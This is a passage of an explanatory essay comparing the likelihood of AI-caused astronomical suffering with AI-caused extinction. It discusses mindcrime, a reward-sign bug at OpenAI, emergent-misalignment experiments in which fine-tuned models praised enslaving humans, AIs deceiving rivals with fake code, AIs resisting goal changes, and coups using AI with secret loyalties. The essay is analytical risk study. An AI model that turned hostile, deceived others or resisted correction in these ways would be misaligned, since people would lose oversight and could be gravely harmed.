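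Building an AI that cares about suffering might not be enough to prevent this. Sotala and Gloor note that the AI might care only about humans, or only about minds that resemble them. It might also be a strict utilitarian that subtracts suffering from happiness and tries to avoid delay. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If designing a painless worker took an extra week, the delay would lose about 6 × 10¹⁹ lives. An AI that let one happy life cancel one miserable one would rather start immediately with workers that suffer, as long as there were fewer of them than that. This limit is more than 800 million times the number of land animals killed for meat in 2020. The AI could reduce the harm by sending the first workers out and replacing their software once the painless design was ready.

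People could also create miserable workers without any AI takeover. Bostrom imagines an economy of emulated human brains in which anxious or unhappy minds are the most productive. Firms that kept their workers happy would then lose business to firms that didn't. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulated workers to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that he is right only if happy workers are also the profitable ones.

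### Simulations that contain someone

Bostrom uses the word "mindcrime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. An AI may model minds to make accurate predictions, and a more accurate model of a mind reproduces more of what the mind does. If computational functionalism is right, a sufficiently detailed model of a person in agony would also be in agony.

Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that creates simulated humans, puts them in various situations to study psychology and sociology, then destroys them. It might also rerun the evolution of life to estimate how often intelligent species arise and whether it will meet any. Tomasik thinks researchers might simulate organisms that have never existed, and that an AI at war might simulate great numbers of possible battles in detail. DiGiovanni notes that almost any ambitious plan benefits from better forecasts, so AI systems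 with very different goals would have a reason to run such simulations. They might leave the suffering in because removing it would make the results less accurate or would take effort.

This route may not require expansion beyond our solar system. A complete simulation of Earth's evolutionary history, with sentient animals, would contain about as much suffering as has ever existed on Earth. A thousand runs would contain a thousand times as much, which would meet Daniel's original definition.

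However, simulating more detail takes more computation, so an AI has a reason to leave out anything that doesn't affect the answer. Weather forecasters don't track every molecule of air, and an AI estimating how often evolution produces a species with rockets probably doesn't have to model the nerves of every worm. Mindcrime is therefore most likely where the answer depends on how a particular mind works, as it might when an AI predicts what a person will do. The AI's designers could forbid it to model people in that much detail, but the rule would be hard to write because nobody knows how much detail it takes for a model to feel pain.

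Simulations run by humans might contain more suffering than those run by an alien AI. Tomasik expects our descendants to simulate creatures that resemble themselves, which are more likely to be sentient. Sotala and Gloor also worry about entertainment. A player in an ordinary computer game may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. Most players only want a good fight, but if future games gave those opponents feelings, the victims could greatly outnumber the players.

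People could also spread suffering by populating other planets with real animals, which would go hungry and be hunted by predators as they are on Earth. DiGiovanni thinks the incentive may be fairly weak, although some people value wild nature for its own sake. Tomasik estimates that making a planet habitable would take thousands of years, by which time digital minds would probably have made it unnecessary.

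### Minds that cannot report their condition

In Daniel's example of an accident caused by well-meaning people, the first generation of sentient AIs is "voiceless", meaning they can't communicate in written language. Their makers want useful software, and if it works and never complains, nobody has an obvious reason to check whether it is suffering.

Chatbots have complicated this since 2017 because they write fluently about feelings, though most software still produces no language. But what a chatbot writes is poor evidence of whether it has feelings. Chatbots learned to write about feelings from text by people, so one that reports pain may only be repeating what people write. A company can also train a chatbot to deny having feelings, whether or not it has any.

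Tomasik has developed the idea furthest. Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines* defines the term as parts of a larger system that might suffer to some degree, usually ones too simple to speak up for themselves. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that people may already regard some systems, such as automated stock trading, as slightly conscious.

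The welfare of a mind's parts can differ from the welfare of the whole. Tomasik borrows a thought experiment in which the citizens of China run a single mind by using telephones to imitate the signals between neurons. That mind could be cheerful while the people on the telephones were miserable. Similarly, a simulated paradise of blissful people might run on components that suffer, and its inhabitants could only learn of this through philosophy. Tomasik suggests that such a paradise could contain more suffering subroutines than a galaxy of paperclip factories, because humanlike brains are complicated and factory robots may not be.

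If very simple programs count morally, the only sure way to prevent their suffering is to stop computing. But Tomasik is undecided about how much they matter, and says he feels little for most present-day software. It also isn't clear how to count their interests. Suppose 20 programs write data to the same part of a disk, each overwriting the last. This could count as 19 frustrated wishes, or as 20 satisfied ones if each program only wanted something written there. An s-risk also requires severe suffering, and few people would say that overwriting a file causes it. Anyone who would say so should expect an s-risk in almost every future with large-scale computing. Everyone else can leave the simplest programs out of the estimate.

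More sophisticated minds that can't say whether they are suffering are a more serious worry, but an early mistake would have to go uncorrected for a long time to become an s-risk. Sotala and Gloor recommend research on which biological processes and algorithms produce suffering. People who understood that could check a program's design instead of relying on what it wrote. They would have years to correct the mistake, unless somebody had already copied the flawed design across space or handed control to an AI that didn't care about suffering.

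### Factory farming and slavery

Indifference has already caused suffering on an enormous scale. Ships carried nearly 12 million Africans across the Atlantic into slavery, a trade that Sotala and Gloor link to advances in seafaring. DiGiovanni argues that slaveholders mostly wanted labor and permitted the suffering because they gave their victims little or no moral consideration. DiGiovanni makes an exception for corporal punishment, which slaveholders deliberately inflicted to maintain control, so slavery is also a partial precedent for agential s-risks.

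Factory farming is a purer case of suffering as a side effect, because hardly anyone involved wanted the animals to suffer. Farmers and their customers wanted cheap meat and eggs. By DiGiovanni's figures, the industry killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. The human population roughly doubled in that time, so the number of animals killed per person more than tripled. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the share of farmed animals on factory farms at 93% and added about 80 billion farmed fish a year.

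In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen thinks this record may be a bad sign for digital minds that people view mainly as tools. Like hens, worker programs would have no vote or bargaining power, their owners would profit from them, and customers would never see them. Producers could also multiply them faster than farmers can breed chickens, because copying software takes seconds.

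Other features of animal farming don't carry over to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe biological minds as a small corner of the space of possible minds. Farmers have to work with animals that evolved to feel pain, hunger and fear, whereas programmers can choose a different design. Much of a hen's misery also comes from crowding, which saves the farmer money, but giving a program pleasant surroundings might cost almost nothing.

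The ability to redesign a creature improves its welfare only if the designer cares about that welfare or saves money by improving it. Breeders have redesigned chickens mainly to produce more meat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that the birds may be in pain for the last two weeks of their lives because their joints can't support their weight.

Copying also makes the outcome closer to all or nothing. Reformers have to improve farms one at a time, but a programmer who finds a painless design can use it for every worker. If the chosen design suffers, so will all its copies. The chance of an s-risk from worker programs is therefore roughly the chance that a few widely used designs suffer, however many workers there are.

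The end of slavery offers limited reassurance about digital workers. Enslaved people could revolt, escape and publish accounts of their experiences, which helped end slavery. An owner could design digital workers that do none of these things. Sotala and Gloor also cite West's point that industrial machines reduced the demand for forced labor. Replacing digital workers with other machines would reduce suffering only if the replacements felt nothing.

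Both precedents concern human behavior, so they are more informative about futures in which people keep control. We can't infer from them what kind of workers a misaligned AI would build, but they show that suffering can become very common when it is a by-product of something useful and the victims can't make anyone stop.

### Reasons to think this route is improbable

Efficient computation may not need sentience. Calculators do arithmetic without wanting anything, and an AI with no interest in experience for its own sake would then have no reason to build sentient systems. Tomasik replies that consciousness appears useful for planning and for keeping track of oneself, and that several kinds of animal seem to have developed it. An AI might therefore end up with sentient workers because the most capable designs are sentient. He admits that his argument may only reflect a failure to imagine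 intelligence without consciousness.

Sentient workers might also do their jobs without suffering. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds that run on "gradients of bliss" and choose between good and better experiences. Reinforcement learning, which trains programs with numerical rewards, offers a parallel. Suppose a program gets −10 for touching a hot plate and 0 for leaving it alone. Adding 10 to every reward changes these to 0 and 10, and the program still learns to leave the plate alone. In general, let Q be the total reward that a program expects from an action, with each later step counting for a fraction *g* of the one before. If the program runs indefinitely and every reward rises by *c*, then:

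new Q = old Q + c ÷ (1 − g)

If *g* is 0.9 and *c* is 10, the value of every action rises by 100, so the best action stays the best. A program can therefore learn to avoid mistakes without receiving a negative number.

But nobody knows whether a reward of zero would feel neutral. Distress may depend on whether things go worse than expected, and adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change that, because the program's expectations rise too. The equation shows that punishment and a smaller reward can teach the same behavior, but not how either would feel.

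Brauner and Grosse-Holz give further reasons why designed minds might suffer less than animals. Animals escape from pain quickly and prolong pleasure, so pain has to be more intense than pleasure to teach the same lesson. A single injury can also reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than any single meal could increase it. And animals get bored with pleasures because those that never stopped eating had fewer young. None of this applies to a mind designed from scratch. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude only that the normal welfare of such minds is unknown, not that it would be positive. DiGiovanni thinks an s-risk from worker programs is unlikely if painless minds are very easy to design, but if they are hard to design, some agents won't make the effort.

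Most agents would rather be happy than miserable, many want others to be happy too, and very few value suffering for its own sake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents will probably either share our values or care about unrelated things, since values exactly opposite to ours are only a tiny fraction of possible values. They also think that even a little concern for sentient tools could greatly reduce their suffering, because most of it could probably be avoided with little loss of productivity.

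This is a strong argument against suffering as a goal, but a much weaker one against suffering as a side effect, which requires only indifference. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that harmful side effects can outweigh the intended benefits, citing slavery and factory farming. Preventing most of the suffering might not prevent an s-risk, since even one miserable mind in a million around a single star could amount to one.

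Brauner and Grosse-Holz also differ from Daniel in asking whether a future in which humanity or its successors settle space would be good overall. They expect future agents to create many more minds for the sake of happiness than for suffering, which could make the future good on balance without preventing an s-risk in Daniel's sense. Tomasik considered only suffering, and gave a probability of about 70% that settling space would cause more of it than it prevents. Life on planets uses only a tiny fraction of their stars' energy, so a civilization that used much more could run vastly more minds, and even a low rate of suffering among them would add up to a large total. The 70% isn't the probability of an s-risk, since the increase in suffering could be too small to count as one.

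The last argument is that moral concern has widened. Societies that once accepted slavery have abolished it, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect concern for animals to help end or reform factory farming, perhaps along with cheaper substitutes for meat. They admit that there is little hard evidence for a general trend. Meat consumption per person had risen worldwide for more than fifty years, although in Germany it fell from 62.8 to 59.2 kilograms between 2011 and 2015. They report that attitudes toward animals have probably become more sympathetic over time. If so, the number of victims grew even as sympathy did, so wider concern doesn't guarantee less suffering when a new technology makes the suffering profitable.

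An AI that has taken over may have no moral concern that could expand to include more beings. Christiano suggests that an AI might spare humanity because it cares slightly about people. If that concern extended to the AI's workers, it might also spare them from suffering, so the AI would be less likely to cause either extinction or astronomical suffering. An AI that cared only about biological humans might let people live and still run workers that suffer.

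After a takeover, the probability of suffering as a side effect depends mostly on whether the most efficient designs for capable workers can suffer. If they can, an indifferent AI will probably use them, because it has no reason to spend extra resources on other designs. No experiment has settled whether such designs can suffer, and the historical cases can't settle it because they all involve creatures that had already evolved to feel pain.

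### What AI companies have done about AI welfare

In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced a research program on the possible welfare of its models. That August it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, while saying it was very uncertain whether the models had any moral status. In November it promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them.

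Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, disagreed with this approach. He argued in August 2025 that companies shouldn't build AI that seems conscious. If developers followed that advice by making models without the capacities that might produce consciousness, there would be fewer minds that could suffer. But if they only trained models to stop mentioning feelings, they could create the voiceless minds that Daniel warned about.

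Researchers were also trying to find out which systems might matter morally. Shiller and colleagues, for instance, published a consciousness model in 2026. Tests based on such models could eventually help assess minds that can't describe their own condition.

These efforts are mildly good news about futures in which people stay in control, because some developers have started to consider AI welfare before there is strong evidence that AI can suffer. But early concern doesn't always prevent later harm. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and factory farming still became widespread more than a century later. The company measures also apply to chatbots, which can produce complaints, while the most likely victims of an s-risk are programs that no customer talks to.

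The measures would do little to change what happens after a takeover, unless developers manage to give AI systems concern for other digital minds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2014) leaves open whether AI would cause more suffering under human control or outside it. In the earlier illustration with a ratio of 0.18, the chance of an s-risk without a takeover was 1%. If welfare work halved that chance, the ratio would fall to 0.14.

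## Suffering caused deliberately, by conflict or by a training error

The main argument that s-risks are far less likely than extinction is that nearly all the goals an AI could have are unrelated to suffering. An AI with one of those goals might kill people to get resources or to remove a rival, and it might cause suffering as a side effect. But it would have no reason to seek suffering, because tormenting people would only waste its time and energy.

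### A small target

Yudkowsky made this argument in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a LessWrong reference page last updated in 2017. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk that an AI brings about something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. This is close to defining s-risks as outcomes worse than extinction, and much narrower than Daniel's definition.

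Yudkowsky describes an AI's goal as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and the AI tries to bring about the outcome with the highest score. If the rule counts only paperclips, the best outcome has no people in it, happy or miserable, because their atoms could be paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks most simple rules would "merely" kill us. For torment to get the highest score, the rule has to single out minds and reward their pain. He therefore calls a hyperexistential catastrophe "a much smaller target". He gives no probability, and adds in brackets that this is how it seems and "we sure hope so".

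Yudkowsky is much more confident about extinction in his later essay *AGI Ruin*. He writes that, with existing techniques, even getting an AI that isn't nearly certain to kill literally everyone is "an overly large ask". He would gladly accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Anyone who accepts both texts should expect s-risks to be much less likely than extinction, because a takeover would almost always kill people rather than torment them.

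The argument is convincing about goals that arise by accident, but it doesn't cover suffering that is a side effect or that a person inflicts out of cruelty using an obedient AI.

### Goals that nobody draws at random

The usual reply is that developers aim to give AI systems human values, which have a lot to do with suffering. On this view, an AI system's goals are more likely to involve suffering than goals picked at random, even if such goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals.

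Let *q* be the chance that a misaligned AI ends up close to human values. Let *h* be the chance that an AI in that region seeks suffering, and *f* the chance that an AI with any other goal does. Then:

chance that a misaligned AI seeks suffering = q·h + (1 − q)·f

Suppose *q* is 10%, *h* is 1% and *f* is one in a trillion. The chance is then 0.1%, nearly all of it from AI systems close to human values. Making *f* a million times smaller would barely change the total. The size of the whole space of goals matters only if *q* or *h* is also tiny, and the argument about small targets gives no reason to think either is.

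Yudkowsky accepts much of this. If a utility function *V* captures exactly what people value, he writes, an AI that maximizes *V* is close in design to one that maximizes −*V*, which would seek whatever people hate most. In the same way, a calculator that adds 17 and 17 and gets 34 is close in design to one that gets −34, but people don't worry much about this and simply try to prevent the error. He thinks trying to prevent the error may also be the best anyone can do about extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. But fates worse than death are narrow targets, so developers can try to stay far away from them.

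Some LessWrong users reply instead that a good future requires many things to go right, while a terrible one requires only one to go badly wrong. However, this compares good futures with all others, including a universe of paperclips, which may contain no suffering at all. The reply therefore doesn't help Daniel's comparison of astronomical suffering with extinction.

### A pit around a peak

LessWrong users have also pictured the possible AI designs as a landscape in which height represents how good the resulting future is. Most of it is a flat plain of AI systems that simply kill everyone. A tall, sharp peak represents AI that shares human values. A pit much deeper than the peak is high surrounds it and represents designs that are almost right but produce horrifying results. Someone who thinks a project is more likely to end in the pit than on the peak might prefer that it stay on the plain,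 even though everyone would die.

The picture shows how good or bad each outcome is, but not how likely it is. If developers have no idea how to aim, they will almost certainly end up on the plain, however deep the pit is. If they get better at aiming, the pit becomes a more serious danger.

An essay by Tomasik on the website Reducing Suffering describes the risk of a near miss as a curve that rises and then falls as alignment research improves. The risk is about zero with no research, because the AI's values have nothing to do with human values, and zero with perfect research, because the AI shares them. Suppose modest research gives developers a 50% chance of getting close to human values and a 40% chance of full success once they are close. The chance of getting close but failing is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If better research raises both figures to 95%, that chance falls to about 5%. Only some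 of these failures would be near misses of the kind that matters here, in which the AI cares about suffering in the wrong way.

Partial success at alignment could therefore raise the probability ratio by making extinction less likely and near misses more likely. Yudkowsky expects nearly complete failure, which is one reason his ratio would be low.

Tomasik gives two examples of near misses. In the first, which he calls SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, but a stray cosmic ray hits its memory and reverses their sign. The AI then fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. Tomasik calls this a toy example, since error-correcting memory would fix the error from the cosmic ray, and separate teams could check one another's work for human mistakes.

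In the second example, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its understanding of happiness is slightly wrong. The minds it creates suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each mind would suffer much less than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering. But the example is easier to believe, because it doesn't require a perfect description of human values that is then exactly reversed.

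People sometimes cause harm in this way too. Some Buddhists show compassion by setting captive animals free, and the practice has become a business. Organizations order birds in bulk for release, and hunters wait nearby to catch them again. If nobody cared about birds, nobody would trap them for this purpose. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he thinks this could be different for a powerful AI.

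He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than other failures. An AI that almost shares human values might at least avoid creating minds in the worst agony, while a paperclip maximizer would have no such inhibition when running simulations. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient minds than a well-aligned one.

Even a tiny chance of SignFlip could greatly increase expected suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering. A one-in-a-million chance of the maximum would then double expected suffering. This can be a good reason to guard against sign errors, but it doesn't support Daniel's claim, which is about how probable s-risks are, not how bad they are.

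### A reversed sign at OpenAI

A reversed sign has already made one AI system do the opposite of what its developers wanted. Researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to continue passages from books cheerfully (Ziegler et al., 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). People chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations, and the researchers used these choices to train a second model that gave each continuation a score, called a reward. They then trained the language model to write high-reward text, with a penalty for moving too far from natural language.

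If training works perfectly, the result is:

new probability of a text ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

Here *r* is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1 and three continuations, equally likely before training, have rewards of 2, 0 and −2. After training, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the sign of *r* is reversed, the worst continuation has the 87% probability.

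That is roughly what happened when a code reorganization introduced a bug. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. As a result, the model was trained towards negative text while still writing natural language. Because raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggest giving every human rater a way to stop the process, like the cord any Toyota factory worker can pull to halt the production line.

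The bug shows that a system can competently do the reverse of what its makers wanted. But it is weak evidence about powerful AI, because the model could only write text and the researchers found the problem as soon as they looked. Developers of a far more capable system would probably notice if it tried to do the opposite of everything they asked. The error would be much more dangerous if it occurred after release, or if the AI could already resist correction during training. Many sign errors would also affect only part of a system, leaving it broken or indifferent to human values rather than perfectly opposed to them.

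The model produced what the instructions ranked lowest, which was sexually explicit text, rather than the worst thing in the world. Similarly, an AI with a reversed goal would create vast suffering only if the original goal ranked suffering below everything else. If the goal counted only happiness, an empty universe would get the lowest possible score because it would contain no happiness.

Yudkowsky therefore suggests limiting what an early AI knows about the outcomes people fear most. People who label training examples could give death and everything worse than death the same label, so the AI never learns to tell them apart. He also considers making the AI regard a piece of paper with a certain code on it as the worst thing possible, so that an AI whose goal was reversed would fill the universe with harmless paper. But he thinks the AI would see that such paper is dangerous only because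 of its own odd goal, and would leave that goal out of its successors.

A drawback of this approach is that an AI unable to tell torture from death can't be trusted to choose between them. Yudkowsky has in mind an AI that carries out limited tasks for its operators and otherwise avoids large effects on the world.

### How narrow training made models hostile

More recent experiments suggest that surprisingly little further training can make a well-behaved model harmful. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took language models that normally behaved well and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators, recommending crimes and saying that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

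*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the models had apparently picked up something about the intentions behind the code.

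Other researchers have found the effect after training models on bad medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and music, and tasks where the models learned to cheat for reward.

Nadaf thinks narrow training activates a character that the model could already play. To find this character, he had a model read the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity showed how it represented the speaker. This pattern was similar across four unrelated subjects, with 657 times the overlap expected by chance. When Nadaf blocked the pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added it to a model with no harmful training, up to 45.4% of answers were misaligned.

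These results come from a single medium-sized model. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so it may have interfered with learning more generally. Nadaf also didn't reproduce the most important part of the original result. In his tests, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the classroom version.

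Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of an evil character. They measured how similar 822 questions were to the harmful training examples, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, models gave more evil answers to questions closer to the training examples. The average correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. Telling a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. They reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, so the figure slightly overstates the relationship, but they found it in many other layers too.

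The form of the training examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also found that a correction based on a model trained on insecure code worsened a model trained on bad medical advice. If they are right, misalignment has no single internal cause that developers can find and remove.

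Both explanations count against treating an AI's goals as a random draw. Training on a few thousand examples can make a helpful model express hostility, which a random change to its settings would almost never do. The models learned from text written by people, which contains many villains but few machines that pursue a goal like making paperclips with indifference to people. This makes it more plausible that a misaligned AI would be hostile to people.

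The experiments provide much less evidence about *h*, the chance that such an AI would seek suffering. A wish to enslave or kill people leads more directly to takeover and extinction than to astronomical suffering. Nadaf's pattern also came from a contrast between recklessness and caution, and recklessness isn't the same as cruelty. Hostile answers to one question in five don't show that a model would pursue a hostile aim for years. At most, the evidence shows that some goals close to human values are hostile and that developers can give an AI such goals by accident. Nobody has measured how many of those goals involve causing suffering for its own sake.

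### Why rational agents might still fight

AI systems could also cause suffering in a conflict, even if none of them wants suffering for its own sake. Conflict between very capable agents is puzzling because it wastes things both sides want. The political scientist James Fearon raised the same puzzle about states in his 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want a group of stars worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting it. Each can therefore expect 50 − 10, or 40, from war, so both would prefer an even split, which gives them 50 each. Fearon argued that a deal both sides prefer to war always exists if both lose something by fighting and the prize can be divided, and gave two main reasons why rational parties may fail to reach one.

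The first is private information. Suppose A is equally likely to be weak, with a 50% chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 90% chance, and B doesn't know which. A weak A will accept 40, but a strong one won't accept less than 80. If B offers 80, it keeps 20 for certain. If it offers 40, it keeps 60 when A is weak, but when A is strong there is a war, from which B can expect 10 − 10 = 0. The lower offer is worth 30 on average, so B rationally accepts a 50% risk of war. A strong A would like to reveal its strength, but claiming to be strong doesn't help, because a weak A would claim the same.

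The second reason is that the parties can't commit to keeping a deal. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but A will soon have a 90% chance of winning. A can then demand at least 80, leaving B with 20 or less. If B attacks now, it can expect 40. Both would be better off if A left B with 45 forever, but A will have no reason to keep a promise to do so once it is stronger. This problem could be severe for AI systems, since one that finds a better design or copies itself onto many more computers might become much stronger within days.

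There are good reasons to think highly capable agents would solve both problems. They might let each other inspect their code, which could reveal their strength and intentions better than any human spy could. They could also build a new AI together and give it the power to enforce their agreement. The prize would also be easy to divide, because the universe contains so many stars.

These solutions require each side to be sure that the code it inspects is the code the other side runs. A deceptive AI could show a harmless copy, and the systems may come into conflict before they have reliable ways to check. Systems that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. If each side rushes to commit to a tough position before the other does, both may end up bound to carry out threats that neither wanted to use.

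### When a threat leads to suffering

A war between AIs might destroy only machines. For conflict to cause an s-risk, one side usually has to threaten to create suffering, which makes sense only if the other side cares about suffering. An AI that wanted to coerce another AI that valued only paperclips would threaten to destroy paperclips instead.

This route is therefore most likely when at least one powerful agent has values like ours. Yudkowsky points out that if an AI shares human values but can be blackmailed, the worst outcome by human standards is also the most effective threat against it. As with near misses, partial success at aligning AI could make astronomical suffering more likely. For the threat to work, the target would also have to believe that the threatened minds, which might be simulations, could suffer.

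A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so the suffering comes from threats that fail. Let *G* be what the threatener gains if the target gives in, *C* the cost of carrying out the threat, and *r* the chance that the target refuses. If the threatener always carries out a refused threat, making one is worthwhile when (1 − *r*)·*G* is greater than *r*·*C*, which means:

r < G ÷ (G + C)

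If *G* is 100 and *C* is 1, the threat is worthwhile unless the target refuses more than 99% of the time. An AI may need very few resources to create suffering, so it might still threaten a target that usually refuses, and it would carry out most of those threats.

A common answer is that a well-designed AI would never give in, which works if the threatener knows how the AI will behave. If *r* is 100%, threats gain the threatener nothing and use up its resources. A rational threatener also has no reason to carry out a threat after a refusal, unless it wants a reputation for doing so or has already committed itself. But if the threatener thinks there is a 2% chance that the AI is bluffing, the threat in the example is still worthwhile.

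Some agents might punish without expecting any gain. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems could develop vengeful motives if their training rewards the same behavior that made revenge useful to our ancestors. Fear of retaliation deters others from cheating an agent known to take revenge, so the motive may benefit the agent on average even though each act of revenge wastes resources.

This route requires four conditions: there are several powerful agents, one of them cares about suffering, another is willing to exploit that, and they fail to reach a deal. All four seem unlikely to occur together, but they aren't independent, because a world with many powerful AI systems has more chances for each of the other three to occur. There is also no record of conflicts between such systems from which to estimate how often they end badly.

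### Cruel people with obedient AI

People might cause an s-risk on purpose even if alignment works perfectly. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann examined the danger from leaders with strong malevolent traits, mainly psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism. They discuss Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples of what such people can do with great power. People with these traits may be rare, but some are eager for power and good at manipulating others, so they could be more common among rulers than in the general population.

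Even the most powerful dictators have had to rely on soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can quietly ignore orders, and every dictator eventually dies. AI could remove these limits. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation that coups have always needed, because AI systems could replace soldiers and officials. They also warn that somebody could build AI with secret loyalties to one person. A ruler's wishes might outlast the ruler, since DiGiovanni notes that an AI with a fixed goal has a strong reason to prevent anyone, including its own successors, from changing that goal.

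It is less clear why such a ruler would want suffering on a cosmic scale. Dictators have mostly used terror to stay in power, and someone whose AI army can't rebel has little need for terror. Most sadists want to hurt particular people. A ruler who had already won might lose interest in hurting anyone and build palaces and monuments instead.

Revenge and ideology are more worrying motives, because they can seem righteous to the people who hold them. Tomasik observes that many Christians and Muslims have believed for centuries that it is just to torture most of humanity forever. Nearly all of them leave the task to God, but a ruler with that belief and an obedient AI could try to build a hell. Tomasik expects ordinary human instincts to prevent the worst changes in values, since people's brains are much alike and hardly anyone wants as much suffering as possible. This is more reassuring about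 humanity as a whole than about a single ruler whom nobody can remove.

The probability that a malevolent ruler causes astronomical suffering depends on a few factors that people can discuss separately. Suppose that, if there is no AI takeover, there is a 5% chance that one person or small group gains permanent control, a 20% chance that such a ruler is malevolent, and a 5% chance that a malevolent ruler creates suffering on a cosmic scale. The combined probability is 0.05%, far below a 10% chance of extinction. If each factor is three times as high, the combined probability is 1.35%. Someone who thinks AI will make permanent dictatorship easy should therefore take this risk much more seriously than someone who expects power to remain divided.

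Better alignment makes AI-caused extinction less likely but does not stop a cruel person from ordering an AI to cause suffering. Developers could reduce this danger by training AI to refuse such orders from anyone, including its owners. But an AI trained this way is less obedient, so people will find it harder to correct if it is wrong about what counts as cruel.

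## Published estimates of the two probabilities

Thousands of researchers and forecasters have estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Hardly anyone has published a probability for AI-related astronomical suffering, and people who compare the two risks mostly do so without giving numbers.

### Two judgments of "much less likely"

As of October 2025, 80,000 Hours guessed that the likelihood of outcomes worse than extinction is "very low, much lower than risks of human extinction", which is partly why it focuses more on extinction. Its main argument is that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, so there may be strong incentives to prevent such outcomes. But it warns that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks, which makes the likelihood hard to judge.

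This guess contradicts Daniel less directly than it seems to. 80,000 Hours takes s-risks more seriously when they are defined more broadly. It thinks future suffering could far exceed Earth's total to date, particularly if the population becomes much larger and its members' lives vary widely. Daniel's original definition covers many such futures, including some that nearly everyone would prefer to extinction. The guess also includes s-risks and extinction from every cause. If AI and other causes each had a 5% chance of killing everyone, counting all extinction instead of only AI-caused extinction would make an s-risk look roughly half as likely by comparison.

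In a 2023 guide for the successor to Daniel's organization, DiGiovanni writes that "the worst s-risks seem much less likely" than human extinction. This claim also covers fewer outcomes than Daniel's. Suppose AI-related s-risks have a total probability of 5%, the worst ones account for a tenth of that, and extinction has a probability of 10%. The ratio of s-risk probability to extinction probability is then 0.5 for all s-risks and 0.05 for the worst, so Daniel and DiGiovanni could both be right. However, the guide doesn't support Daniel's claim, because DiGiovanni doesn't say that the milder s-risks are about as likely as extinction.

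DiGiovanni had little reason to exaggerate how unlikely the worst s-risks are. The guide argues for working on s-risks, and its argument relies on the worst futures containing much of the suffering we should expect. DiGiovanni admits that the low probability of these futures makes the work less valuable to people who expect future civilization to be very good. DiGiovanni's judgment is therefore more persuasive than the same judgment from a skeptic. However, "much less likely" could mean ten times less likely or ten thousand times less likely.

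### A range from 0.1% to 10%

*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a LessWrong post written after the release of GPT-4, estimates a 0.1% to 10% probability of an s-risk between now and shortly after the arrival of superintelligence. That period is too short for suffering to spread across space, so the estimate is presumably of the chance that the outcome becomes unavoidable by then.

The range comes from two guesses. The writer gives a 90% chance that several AI systems become very powerful at around the same time, because progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was fairly slow and no single system had gotten far ahead. The writer guesses that an s-risk is 1% to 10% as likely as that situation. A single failure to cooperate could start a war, and the AI responsible might need only 1% of the others' power to start it.

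Multiplying the guesses gives 0.9 × 1% = 0.9% at the low end and 0.9 × 10% = 9% at the high end. The high end is close to the published 10%, but the published low end of 0.1% is only a ninth of the calculated one. The writer may have widened the range to allow for error. In a reply below the post, the writer calls the one-tenth figure a wild guess.

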